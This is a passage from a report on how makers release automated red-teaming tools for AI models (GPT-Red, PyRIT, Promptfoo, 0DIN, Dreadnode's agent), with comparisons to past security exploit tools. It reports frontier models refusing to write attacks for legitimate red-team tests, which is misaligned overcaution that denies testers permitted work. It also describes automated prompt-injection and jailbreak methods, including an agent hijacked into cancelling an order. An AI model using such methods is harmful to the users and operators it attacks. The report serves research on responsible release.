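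Fixed versions help with that problem if the host keeps them long enough. In 2023 OpenAI kept old versions of its newer models for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. A paper submitted to USENIX Security on 25 August 2026 will get a decision on 3 December, so under that policy a version replaced on the day of submission would be gone before the decision. Old versions also keep their faults, so a platform that added markers to protect customers from fake feedback would have to restrict the unprotected version to repeating earlier work.

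The makers could deposit the code with a university or an archive, with instructions to publish it if the service ends. The copy would need to include the judge, the settings and the other software the tool uses. It might still be of little use if the models were no longer available, as would have happened to an optimiser built around Codex after March 2023. The instructions should also name someone to decide whether the code is still too dangerous to publish. For the parts that are already safe to release, USENIX's *Badges* requires a permanent public archive such as Zenodo, and an ordinary code-hosting site no longer qualifies.

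A packaged copy that runs on the user's premises suits the hospital, because its notes need never leave the building if the models run there too. But the makers would no longer see the jobs, and a skilled user might remove the checks or pass the copy on. The makers would have to choose their customers carefully, as in a gated release. The hospital would probably qualify, but the researcher without an institution would still have to look for an open tool.

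## How have makers of automated AI testing tools released them?

Makers of automated AI testing tools have usually published their search code but withheld the parts that are hard to replace, such as specially trained models and newly found attacks. These tools are prompt optimisers that search for inputs that make a model fail by leaking data, following a stranger's instructions or answering a request it should refuse. Red-teamers and attackers want the same results, so the makers can't remove the harmful use without removing the useful one. Their choices range from OpenAI's GPT-Red, which nobody outside the company can use, to Nvidia's garak, which anyone can download.

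### OpenAI's GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and announced on 15 July 2026. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses in a model before release and to generate attacks that new models learn to resist during training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a real failure and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

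To test GPT-Red, OpenAI made its own copy of a public prompt-injection test. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and outsiders can't repeat them without GPT-Red.

GPT-Red's 84% success rate, compared with 13% for people, could come from better attacks or from more attempts, and the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts for either. If every attempt, by a person or by GPT-Red, had an independent 1% chance of success, 14 attempts per scenario would succeed in about 13% of scenarios, and 182 attempts in about 84%. If GPT-Red did better only because it made more attempts, an attacker could match it by running a public optimiser for longer, and withholding GPT-Red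 would prevent little.

OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, and gave the same job to GPT-5.5, which had instructions but no special training as an attacker. GPT-Red succeeded in more of the scenarios while processing less text. Its training therefore seems to help, though ten scenarios are too few to show how much.

The 0.05% figure probably understates how often a new attacker would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had trained on attacks from the same source. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more, and OpenAI puts that attack's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at under 10%. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could therefore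 still help someone attack GPT-5.6, and it might help more against models from companies that have never trained against it.

OpenAI offers two arguments for its approach. The first is that separating GPT-Red from the models it sells keeps malicious abilities away from attackers. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company calls the model too dangerous to share, but OpenAI doesn't use those words in its announcement. The second is that others couldn't easily train such an attacker from the idea alone, as Chris Choquette-Choo, a researcher on the project, told MIT Technology Review. The team had worked on it for more than a year with the computing resources of one of the world's richest companies.

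GPT-Red is hard to copy, which makes withholding it more effective, though that isn't in itself a reason to withhold it. The difficulty may also explain why OpenAI was willing to publish a paper about the method, since a reader who wanted to copy the tool would still have to pay for the training.

People without GPT-Red can still discover the same attacks. After MIT Technology Review published its article, a separate team reported that it had found an attack very similar to one of GPT-Red's at about the same time. The team's attack was part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack first, but it has updated its paper to acknowledge the other work. Unlike a human attacker, GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation or use images, so OpenAI still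 employs human testers. It sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person found and asks for every variation.

The main drawback of withholding GPT-Red is that other developers cannot use it to strengthen their own models. OpenAI did not offer them access in its announcement, but it has shared findings in at least one case. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent, made by the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested by July. Sharing findings in this way lets other developers benefit from the tool without having access to it, but only for systems that OpenAI chooses to attack.

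### Open tools and Microsoft's hosted version

Nvidia, Anthropic and Microsoft have each released an automated testing tool as open source. Nvidia's garak, whose licence lets anyone use and change the code, scans a model for jailbreaks, prompt injections and data leaks. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to prompt another and bring out worrying behaviour. Microsoft's PyRIT is a Python library that security teams use to write their own automated tests.

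When Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT in February 2024, its red team was already using the library. The team had found its older tool, Counterfit, unsuitable for generative AI. Microsoft also credited garak and earlier academic projects. Anyone could therefore already get an automated attack tool, which lowered the marginal risk of releasing PyRIT.

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source testing tools, including garak and PyRIT, and records new versions of those two in September and October 2026. Microsoft has kept PyRIT open for more than two and a half years. This is only weak evidence that the release did no harm, because Microsoft rarely learns what people do with their copies.

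The benefits of openness are easier to observe. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran PyRIT to see how well it tests AI agents, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-Red. The Alliance found that PyRIT was strong at automated testing and long exchanges with the target, but weak at keeping track of an agent's state and analysing behaviour over long tasks. A security team can use those findings to decide what else it needs.

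Microsoft also sells the AI Red Teaming Agent, a hosted service built on PyRIT. In April, Microsoft (2025) opened a preview to all customers of Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and charged them by use. The service was still a preview in November, when Microsoft (2025) extended it to test AI agents as well as models. Customers can run it on their own machines or in Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud (preview) (classic)*, the cloud lets customers test larger combinations of attacks and risks before launching a product.

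The cloud version accepts fewer targets than the library. Microsoft supports only a fixed list, and customers can test an agent only if they have already deployed it in their own project. This gives some assurance that the customer has authority over the agent, as the code posted on the bank's website did in the invented example. Microsoft describes the list as what the service currently supports, so it is probably a technical limit rather than a check on misuse. The hosted version makes testing more convenient but doesn't make misuse harder, because anyone who can't test a target there can download PyRIT and aim it at whatever they like.

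### Promptfoo and its hosted tests

Developers use Promptfoo to compare prompts and attack their own applications. It is open source, but some of its tests run only on the company's servers. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each aimed at a particular kind of weakness, and describes each one as a trained model that writes attacks.

Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes how the work is split between the user's machine and the company's servers. The user's machine always runs the tests against the target. By default, Promptfoo's servers write the tests and grade the answers. A user can have another model do some of this work, but not for tests of harmful content and bias, tests for fields such as medicine and finance, or several of the security tests. At least nine of the search strategies are also available only through the servers.

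For a hosted test, Promptfoo receives a description of the user's application and the user's email address. If it grades the results too, it receives each test message and the target's reply. It also tracks users' consent to the harmful-content tests. These are some of the records a guarded platform would need, although Promptfoo doesn't say it uses them to check users' purposes.

Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* says free users can send up to 10,000 test requests a month and larger customers can buy more. Its *Configuring Inference* says the limits give everyone fair access and apply even to people who use their own models. The licence lets users change the code, so Promptfoo can reliably enforce a limit only for work on its own servers. Customers who pay for the on-premise edition get the withheld models and can run every test on their own computers without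 sending anything back, so Promptfoo cannot see what they do with the models.

On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which more than 350,000 developers had used by then. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open and continue supporting models from many companies. So far they have kept both promises. Promptfoo still publishes the code under the permissive MIT licence, and its instructions still show users how to have a Claude model grade their results.

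OpenAI planned to build automated security tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. In June, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo as the replacement for Evals, its own hosted testing product that it is closing. OpenAI also has a managed testing service for enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming* page, these customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test. The same page directs developers who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo, whose licence has no such condition.

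The purchase also means that a developer who runs the hosted tests on a product built with a rival's model now sends a description of that product, and perhaps its replies, to a company OpenAI owns. Outsiders can read the open code to see whether it treats rival models fairly, but they can't check the hosted tests that way.

### Mozilla's 0DIN scanner

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes a testing tool and sells early access to new attacks for it. Its AI security team, 0DIN, built the tool on garak and added a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the release of the code with 185 probes, which are ready-made tests for particular attack techniques. Of these, 179 are community probes and six come from a bounty programme that pays researchers for finding new ways to manipulate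 AI systems. The library that scores the results is also open.

Customers of the managed Enterprise edition also get nearly 500 probes from the bounty programme, covering techniques that Mozilla hasn't yet made public. Mozilla says this gives them advance notice. It promises to add probes to the public collection as it discloses more weaknesses, so this works like a staged release in which paying customers come first. The first stage has six public probes, a little over 1% of the number kept private, though Mozilla says it is opening "a meaningful portion" of what it has learned from the bounty programme.

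Mozilla argues generally for openness, saying that locking its tools away would make 0DIN only marginally stronger and leave the wider internet weaker. That argument suits the scanner better than the undisclosed probes, which contain ready-to-use attacks. Delaying publication of the probes protects people only if customers keep them to themselves. Mozilla doesn't describe how it vets customers, and charging for access does little to stop a well-funded attacker. By contrast, *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) promises access to its optimiser to applicants who write from an institutional email address and accept an ethics agreement.

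A private probe is of little use to attackers once developers have fixed the weakness it targets, but GPT-Red can keep producing new attacks. Mozilla's customers keep paying because they want new probes.

### Dreadnode's agent and models that refuse to help

The security company Dreadnode has built an agent that removes most of the programming from these tests. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses attacks, runs them and scores the results. One person used it to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a Meta model from April 2025, in about three hours, and 85% of them succeeded. Promptfoo's free monthly allowance would cover nearly 15 runs of this size if each attack took one request, but many take several.

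The 85% is hard to interpret. Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged them, so some of the successes may be answers that only Kimi would count as harmful. Llama Scout is a mid-size model, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models. Dreadnode hasn't formally compared the agent with expert human testers.

Dreadnode published some of Llama Scout's harmful answers word for word without first coordinating disclosure with Meta. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper and earlier helped create PyRIT, told Help Net Security that the work was mainly meant to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. He argues that the techniques are already public and that the agent mostly changes who can use them and at what scale.

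But access and scale are a large part of the risk. Even without any new technique, an agent that takes instructions in plain English could help some of the 400 would-be misusers in the invented example who still had no working tool after the code was released. Dheekonda acknowledges that tasks which used to require programming skill now take less effort. He thinks the greater danger for organisations is failing to test their own systems before an attacker does.

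The agent also had trouble with legitimate work. Dheekonda reports that the model in charge sometimes refused to put together a proper test because it judged the user's goal harmful. The study used Kimi 2.5 because frontier models with strong safeguards declined to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. An attacker could make the same switch, so in this case refusals limited the testers' choice of model and would have done little to prevent misuse.

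A guarded platform for security testing would face the same problem. It would have to provide a proposer model that does not refuse to write attacks, and rely on its other checks to keep out people who would misuse it. Promptfoo may already work this way, since it applies the label "unaligned" to the harmful-content tests that run only on its servers. The platform would also have to protect such a model from theft, almost as carefully as OpenAI protects GPT-Red.

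### Motive, cost and risk

| Tool | Public part | Part held back | Who can use that part | Reason given for the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | A paper | The trained model | OpenAI's staff | Keeps malicious abilities from attackers |
| 0DIN scanner | Code, scoring library and 185 probes | Nearly 500 probes | Paying customers | Techniques are not yet public |
| Promptfoo | Code and local tests | Models behind some of the tests | Anyone, through its servers; on-premise customers directly | Fair access, for the usage limits |
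| PyRIT | Code | Microsoft's cloud service | Azure customers | None reported |
| garak and Petri | Code | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Dreadnode's agent | A paper with sample answers | The commercial platform | Customers, at a quoted price | None reported |

Cost explains much of the variation in how the tools in the table were released. Once a company has written a program like garak, each extra copy costs it almost nothing. Promptfoo pays for computing every time its servers write or grade a test, so it has to limit free use or charge for it, whether or not it worries about misuse. Mozilla pays researchers for each new technique and earns some of that money back from customers who want early access. A company that publishes its scanner also gains outside testers and more potential customers. Because garak is open, Mozilla could build on it without paying Nvidia.

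It is hard to tell whether makers withhold parts of their tools for safety or for profit, because the parts that would most help a misuser are often the parts that customers will pay for. GPT-Red provides the best evidence of a real safety concern. OpenAI already sells managed security tests to enterprises, so it could probably sell access to GPT-Red, but it has chosen to forgo that income. It does benefit from keeping GPT-Red to itself, since it can test its own models with a tool that its competitors lack. Promptfoo's on-premise edition suggests that preventing misuse isn't the company's main reason for keeping the harmful-content tests on its servers, because the edition lets customers run those tests where the company can't see what they do. Promptfoo might still vet those customers closely before it signs a contract.

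A company can also set different policies for different tools. OpenAI withholds GPT-Red, restricts its managed service to authorised targets and continues to publish Promptfoo. These decisions are consistent if GPT-Red helps attackers much more than Promptfoo does. The ten-scenario comparison with GPT-5.5 makes that plausible, but comparing GPT-Red with the best public tools, on the same targets and with the same budget, would be a stronger test.

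None of these makers has published how often people misused its tool, so the cases can't show which form of release caused the least harm. A person who couldn't get any of the tools would still have alternatives, since Shamsi and colleagues found that ordinary prompt optimisers can weaken safeguards. The cases also include only tools that their makers announced. Other companies may have private testing models that they have never mentioned, in which case full withholding is more common than it appears in the table.

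## What has security research learned from releasing attack tools?

Security researchers have published attack tools for more than thirty years and still disagree about whether the practice does more good than harm. One of the most feared open tools didn't cause the disaster its critics predicted. Criminals got hold of another tool even though it was sold only to approved buyers. Attackers exploit software flaws more often when attack code for them is public, but the code may not be the main cause, because researchers and criminals tend to pick the same flaws.

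In security research, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse software. An exploit is code that takes advantage of that flaw, and a patch is the software maker's fix.

### SATAN

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free program that scanned computers over a network and reported known weaknesses. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema planned to put it on the internet in the spring of 1995, and many of their colleagues were alarmed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995), the head of the US Defense Department's computer security team compared the plan to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. He and others asked Farmer to give SATAN only to a small group of trusted people.

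Farmer refused. Fixes already existed for dozens of known weaknesses, but administrators hadn't installed them, and he thought only a public threat would make them act. He accepted that attackers would use SATAN against many systems in the meantime. A restricted release would also have come too late to keep every copy from attackers, because in February 1995 Farmer had watched an intruder, apparently the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick, steal an early version from another expert's computer.

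Farmer recalled in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) that his employer, Silicon Graphics, told him to give SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a product, drop it or leave, and he chose to leave.

The release was less open than the controversy suggested. In *satan*, the note that accompanied the code, Venema (1995) explained that the program reported problems without exploiting them. The pair had more intrusive tools but chose not to release them. Before the release, the CERT Coordination Center (1995), a response team for internet security, examined a test version and published a list of the weaknesses the program looked for, with advice on fixing each one. The team noted that none of the weaknesses was new, but that an easy, widely available tool raised the threat to sites that hadn't dealt with them. Another response team, CIAC, listed the patches that owners of IBM systems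 needed.

SATAN came out on 5 April 1995. The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". A year later, Dean, a support manager at an internet provider, wrote to a security mailing list that not much had come of it (*Satan?!*, 1996). That is one person's impression, and there seems to be no count of break-ins before and after the release to confirm it.

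Farmer's own hopes were not met either. In December 1996 he scanned 1,734 computers belonging to banks, credit unions, US federal bodies, newspapers and sex sites. Farmer (1996) reported in *Conclusions and Recommendations* that 65% had significant weaknesses and that an intruder could break into 31% with almost no effort. Among 469 randomly chosen computers, the figures were 33% and 17%. He called all these figures upper limits. Without a similar survey from before April 1995, nobody can tell how many administrators SATAN prompted to act, but twenty months of public threat had plainly not made most of these prominent sites secure.

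### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Unlike SATAN, which only found weaknesses, Metasploit can also exploit them. HD Moore released it in 2003 as an open-source framework for writing exploits and running them against other computers. The security company Rapid7 now owns it and sells commercial editions alongside the free framework, which had a new release as recently as November 2026. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, treat it as a standard tool. Makers of intrusion-detection systems also use it to learn what attacks look like.

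Metasploit's success shows that an openly published attack tool can become respectable. A bank can use it to check its own servers, but it also lets people who could never write an exploit attack those servers. It is much harder to tell whether Metasploit has made computers safer, because it has been public from the start and nobody knows how the last two decades would have gone without it.

By contrast, the software company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike only to customers it has vetted. The tool imitates an intruder already inside a network, so that a company can test whether its staff would notice. It dates from 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Criminals avoided the vetting by downloading pirated copies, usually of older versions, from illegal marketplaces. According to Microsoft, attackers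 used one in 2021 against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Over two years, attackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

In April 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, obtained a US court order that let them seize internet domains linked to the pirated copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a change of approach, from going after the servers behind particular families of malware to helping a legitimate tool's maker remove stolen copies.

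In early 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. By then, on average, they were taking copies offline within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. In mid-2024, police forces led by the UK's National Crime Agency had also flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those addresses went offline.

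These figures come from a company with an interest in showing that it can control its product. They also include only detected copies, so they leave out any that attackers hid well. More importantly, an attacker who gave up Cobalt Strike may simply have picked another tool. Microsoft researchers reported in August 2022 that state-backed and criminal groups were adopting Sliver, an open-source tool that does much the same job. The court order came eight months later, so it can't have started the move, though it may have sped it up. If most attackers switched, the number of pirated copies could fall by 80% while the number of attacks barely changed.

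The case is a warning for anyone considering a gated release of a prompt optimiser. Vetting controls who buys the software, but every approved buyer holds a copy that someone can steal. Fortra's clean-up needed help from a large partner, a court and police in several countries, which a university group would not have.

### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

The largest study, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, is by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. It covers nearly 500 organisations, whose 13 million machines contained more than 6 billion instances of vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, exploit code was public for only 6.5% of vulnerabilities, and most of those showed no sign of attack. But 1.3% of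 all vulnerabilities had both public code and signs of attack, and attackers exploited these 15 times as often as the rest, against six times as many companies. Vulnerabilities whose exploits let an attacker run code remotely were exploited about 30 times as often.

Timing seemed to matter too. Computer Weekly's *Publishing exploit code does more harm than good says report* states that researchers had published code before the patch in about a third of cases, and that attackers then gained an average head start of 98 days. Kenna's founder, Ed Bellis, concluded that the practice harms defenders. SC Magazine reported that an earlier volume of the same research, based on 473 flaws exploited in 2019, put the head start at 47 days. The estimate more than doubled between volumes, so it probably depends heavily on the sample or the method.

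The 15-fold difference is a correlation, and a large correlation can arise even if the code has no effect. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws, of which 1,000 are easy to exploit and sit in widely used software. Researchers publish code for half of the easy flaws and 2% of the rest. Attackers go after 20% of the easy flaws and 0.5% of the rest, regardless of whether researchers have published code for them.

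| Flaws | Public exploit code | Number | Number attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and widespread | Yes | 500 | 100 |
| Easy and widespread | No | 500 | 100 |
| All others | Yes | 180 | 1 |
| All others | No | 8,820 | 44 |

Attackers use 101 of the 680 flaws with public code (15%) and 144 of the 9,320 without it (1.5%). Public code appears to make an attack almost ten times as likely, even though it has no effect in this example. In reality it surely helps some attackers, but we can't tell from the Kenna figures how much of the gap it explains. The 1.3% group also contains only flaws that attackers had already used. If Kenna compared it with flaws that nobody had attacked, part of the gap comes from how the group was defined.

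A study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), avoids the problem by following the same flaws over time. In records from 11 million computers, the study identified 18 flaws that attackers were using before the public knew about them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that publicity attracts attackers. But disclosure brings a technical description, news coverage, exploit code and usually a patch within a short time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the code. The 18 flaws are also unusual because attackers were already interested in them before disclosure.

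*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compares several databases with the attacks recorded by the security company Symantec. Exploit-DB, a large public collection of exploits, was a poor guide to which flaws attackers used. The exploit kits that criminals sold to each other were a better guide. Criminals evidently had their own suppliers and ignored much of what researchers published. However, Symantec's records cover only the attacks it could detect, and the criminal market has changed considerably since 2013.

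Claims that public code hastens attacks are also hard to test because nobody reliably records when a flaw is first attacked. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered such dates for 3,756 flaws, but in their first attempt, 40% of the dates were really the day someone had published an exploit. A researcher who used those dates would have found that attacks begin as soon as code appears. Even after they corrected this, 2,401 of the dates were when a catalogue had listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack.

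Attackers can act quickly once an exploit is public. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, cite a case where attackers used one within 22 minutes. Publishing working code before a patch exists is therefore risky, particularly for flaws that an attacker can reach over the internet. The size of the average effect is unknown, but factors of 15 or 30 are probably too high.

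### What defenders gain

Public exploits also help defenders recognise attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a method that turns published exploit code into rules for searching a company's logs. The researchers tested the rules on attacks they recorded using a second exploit for the same flaw, after checking that a different person had written it and that the two exploits shared no common source. A rule could therefore succeed only by matching the attack itself rather than one particular program.

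However, the Cyentia Institute found that detection rules arrived later when researchers released an exploit prematurely, because coordinated releases give security companies time to prepare. Defenders can get most of the benefit from code released after the patch, when it is least useful to attackers.

Some benefits take years to appear. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (2026), Jason Frank, a co-founder of the security company SpecterOps, gives the example of PowerView, an openly published program that maps user accounts and permissions in a company's Windows network. He writes that defenders could reproduce its techniques and build ways to detect them, and that Windows later gained better logging of such activity. His company's business grew out of this work, and he doesn't compare these results with what would have happened without publication.

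The best measurement of defenders' gains concerns a tool that its maker did not publish. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these companies with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures, adding about 36 per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and turned to other companies' software.

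The number of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited did not change, but the firms disclosed many more flaws, so the share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. For example, if firms go from disclosing 1,000 flaws to 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that disclosing many more flaws along with their fixes gave attackers no measurable help.

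Mosk acknowledges that Anthropic chose the firms and that Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. He also can't observe whether users installed the patches. The study doesn't settle whether open or restricted release is better, because it has no comparison group of firms exposed to an openly released Mythos. It does show that defenders can gain a great deal from a restricted tool, and that most of the gain goes to those given access.

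### AI-driven attack frameworks

Open tools that let a language model run an attack are recent. HexStrike AI, which its developer published in 2025, connects a model to more than 150 security programs, so that the model can choose and run them. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it to exploit flaws in Citrix networking equipment, days after Citrix disclosed them. The same month, another company, Straiker, reported on Villager, a similar tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. Users had downloaded Villager about 10,000 times in two months from the main public library of Python software.

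Neither report traced a break-in at a named victim to the tool. Forum users often boast, and a download may come from a student, a security company or an automated copying service. Both companies also sell protection against such threats. The reports show that criminals quickly took an interest and make misuse plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm the releases did.

Attackers can also misuse a hosted model directly, but the host can then intervene, as Anthropic did by banning accounts. When attackers connect a framework to an open-weight model, there is no host to intervene.

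### Coordinated disclosure and GitHub's policy

Researchers who find a software flaw now usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix it and agree on when to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to produce a patch. If the patch arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. The delay protects users from attackers who read the report, and the deadline pushes companies to fix flaws they would otherwise leave.

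People agree less about publishing exploit code than about publishing the flaw itself. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post from the Austrian university JKU, describes the debate over publishing flaws as settled, with most people in favour of coordinated publication, but the debate over exploit code as still heated. Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write such code and found that the software maker's behaviour strongly affected what they did with it. Researchers may therefore be more likely to publish an exploit if the company ignores their reports. The interviewees also tended to place responsibility for misuse on others. Because the study had only 16 participants, all volunteers, it can show how such people reason but not how common each view is.

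Code-hosting sites have to set their own rules for attack tools. In March 2021, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software while attackers were using those flaws on a large scale. Many researchers objected, and some suspected GitHub of protecting its owner. In June 2021, GitHub changed its policy to explicitly allow dual-use security research, including exploits and malware samples. It still forbids using the site to deliver an attack. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may require visitors to log in to see the code or, as a last resort, remove the code, though authors can appeal.

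Under these rules, GitHub judges how people use code as well as what the code could do, and it now hosts many public exploits. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, The (2026) examined more than 93,000 exploit repositories from 2024, which referred to 6,531 different vulnerabilities. A prompt optimiser would easily meet GitHub's policy, but that policy only covers what GitHub will host, so it is little help in deciding whether the tool's makers should publish it.

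*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for extending flaw reporting to AI. The first is a standard report form for flaws in general-purpose models, along with rules of conduct for the people who look for them. The second is that developers run broad disclosure programmes that promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. The third is a shared system for passing a report to everyone it concerns, because the same flaw often affects models from several companies.

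All three would be useful to the makers of a prompt optimiser. If a search returns a prompt that works on five companies' models, the finder would otherwise have to contact each company separately. A researcher without legal protection may hesitate to report a prompt that breaks a company's terms of use, and could tell nobody.

### The law on making tools

Criminal law on attack tools depends mainly on what a tool is for and what its maker intends. Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, member states agree to outlaw making or distributing a program designed mainly for offences such as illegal access, if the maker intends it for that use. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. States can opt out of the part that covers programs.

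The United Kingdom goes further in section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act. It is an offence to make or supply a program intending it for use in a computer crime, and also to supply one *believing* that someone is likely to use it that way. Read literally, the second provision could apply to a researcher who publishes a testing tool in good faith but knows that criminals will download it. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider, among other things, whether people widely use the tool for legitimate purposes.

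Since 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 40 states coordinate their export controls on sensitive goods, has covered software built to create, deliver or control "intrusion software". In 2017, members exempted technical information shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The controls don't apply to software that is freely available to the public, and US rules make a similar exception for published code. A company may therefore need a licence to sell an attack tool to a few carefully vetted foreign customers, but not to make the same tool freely available to everyone.

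A general prompt optimiser is not an obvious target of any of these rules, because its makers design it for ordinary work. A package that combined the optimiser with a judge that scores attempts to hijack other people's AI agents would be much closer to what the rules target. The law is less clear about a person who uses their own account to make a model answer a forbidden question. This breaks the provider's terms, but it may not be unauthorised access to a computer. So the law leaves most of the decision to the makers.

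### How well does the comparison fit a prompt optimiser?

Security researchers can usually name the flaw that an exploit uses. SATAN checked for 12 problems, so administrators could work through the list before the tool was released. A prompt optimiser has no such list because it searches for whatever raises the score, and it may find weaknesses nobody knew about. It therefore resembles the Metasploit framework more than any single exploit inside it, while the optimised prompts and the judge correspond to the exploits. A 90-day rule fits the prompts but not the search code, which can go on finding new prompts after each fix.

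A good software patch also removes a flaw completely, while training a model against an attack usually just makes the attack succeed less often. Suppose a developer reduces an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. A single attempt will probably fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success, and a prompt optimiser makes hundreds. Real attempts are related, so the true chance is lower, but partial fixes clearly protect less well against an attacker who can search automatically.

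The operator of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, whereas developers of open-weight models, like most software companies, have to wait for users to install an update. The Cyentia Institute found that organisations took 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days for SAP and Linux software.

Cobalt Strike may be the closest parallel to a prompt optimiser in lacking a complete fix, since no single patch stops a tool that attackers use after a break-in. Defenders have to detect it in use, and they have had some success because pirated copies must contact a server that the attacker controls, which investigators can find and shut down. A stolen prompt optimiser needs no such server, so a takedown campaign like Fortra's would find very little to shut down. The optimiser sends ordinary requests to a model, which may be running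 on the thief's own computer, and the finished prompt is just text.

The comparison with security research fits optimised scam messages least well, because the model that writes them may have no flaw to report. Whoever finds such messages could still warn banks and email providers, who might improve their filters.

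## What have AI and biology research learned from staged and restricted release?

Staged and restricted releases can give developers time, but only until outsiders rebuild what was withheld or obtain a leaked copy. AI companies have used that time to watch for misuse and, more recently, to give people who defend computer systems a head start. Some biologists have gone further and let an outside body decide who sees their data. These examples apply poorly to a general prompt optimiser because it is much cheaper to rebuild than a large AI model.

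### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

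Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what OpenAI did in those months. In May it published sample texts from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train people and software to recognise generated text. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger models, under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. The groups studied how easily generated disinformation fools people, how extremists might use the model, how biased its output was and how well software could detect that output.

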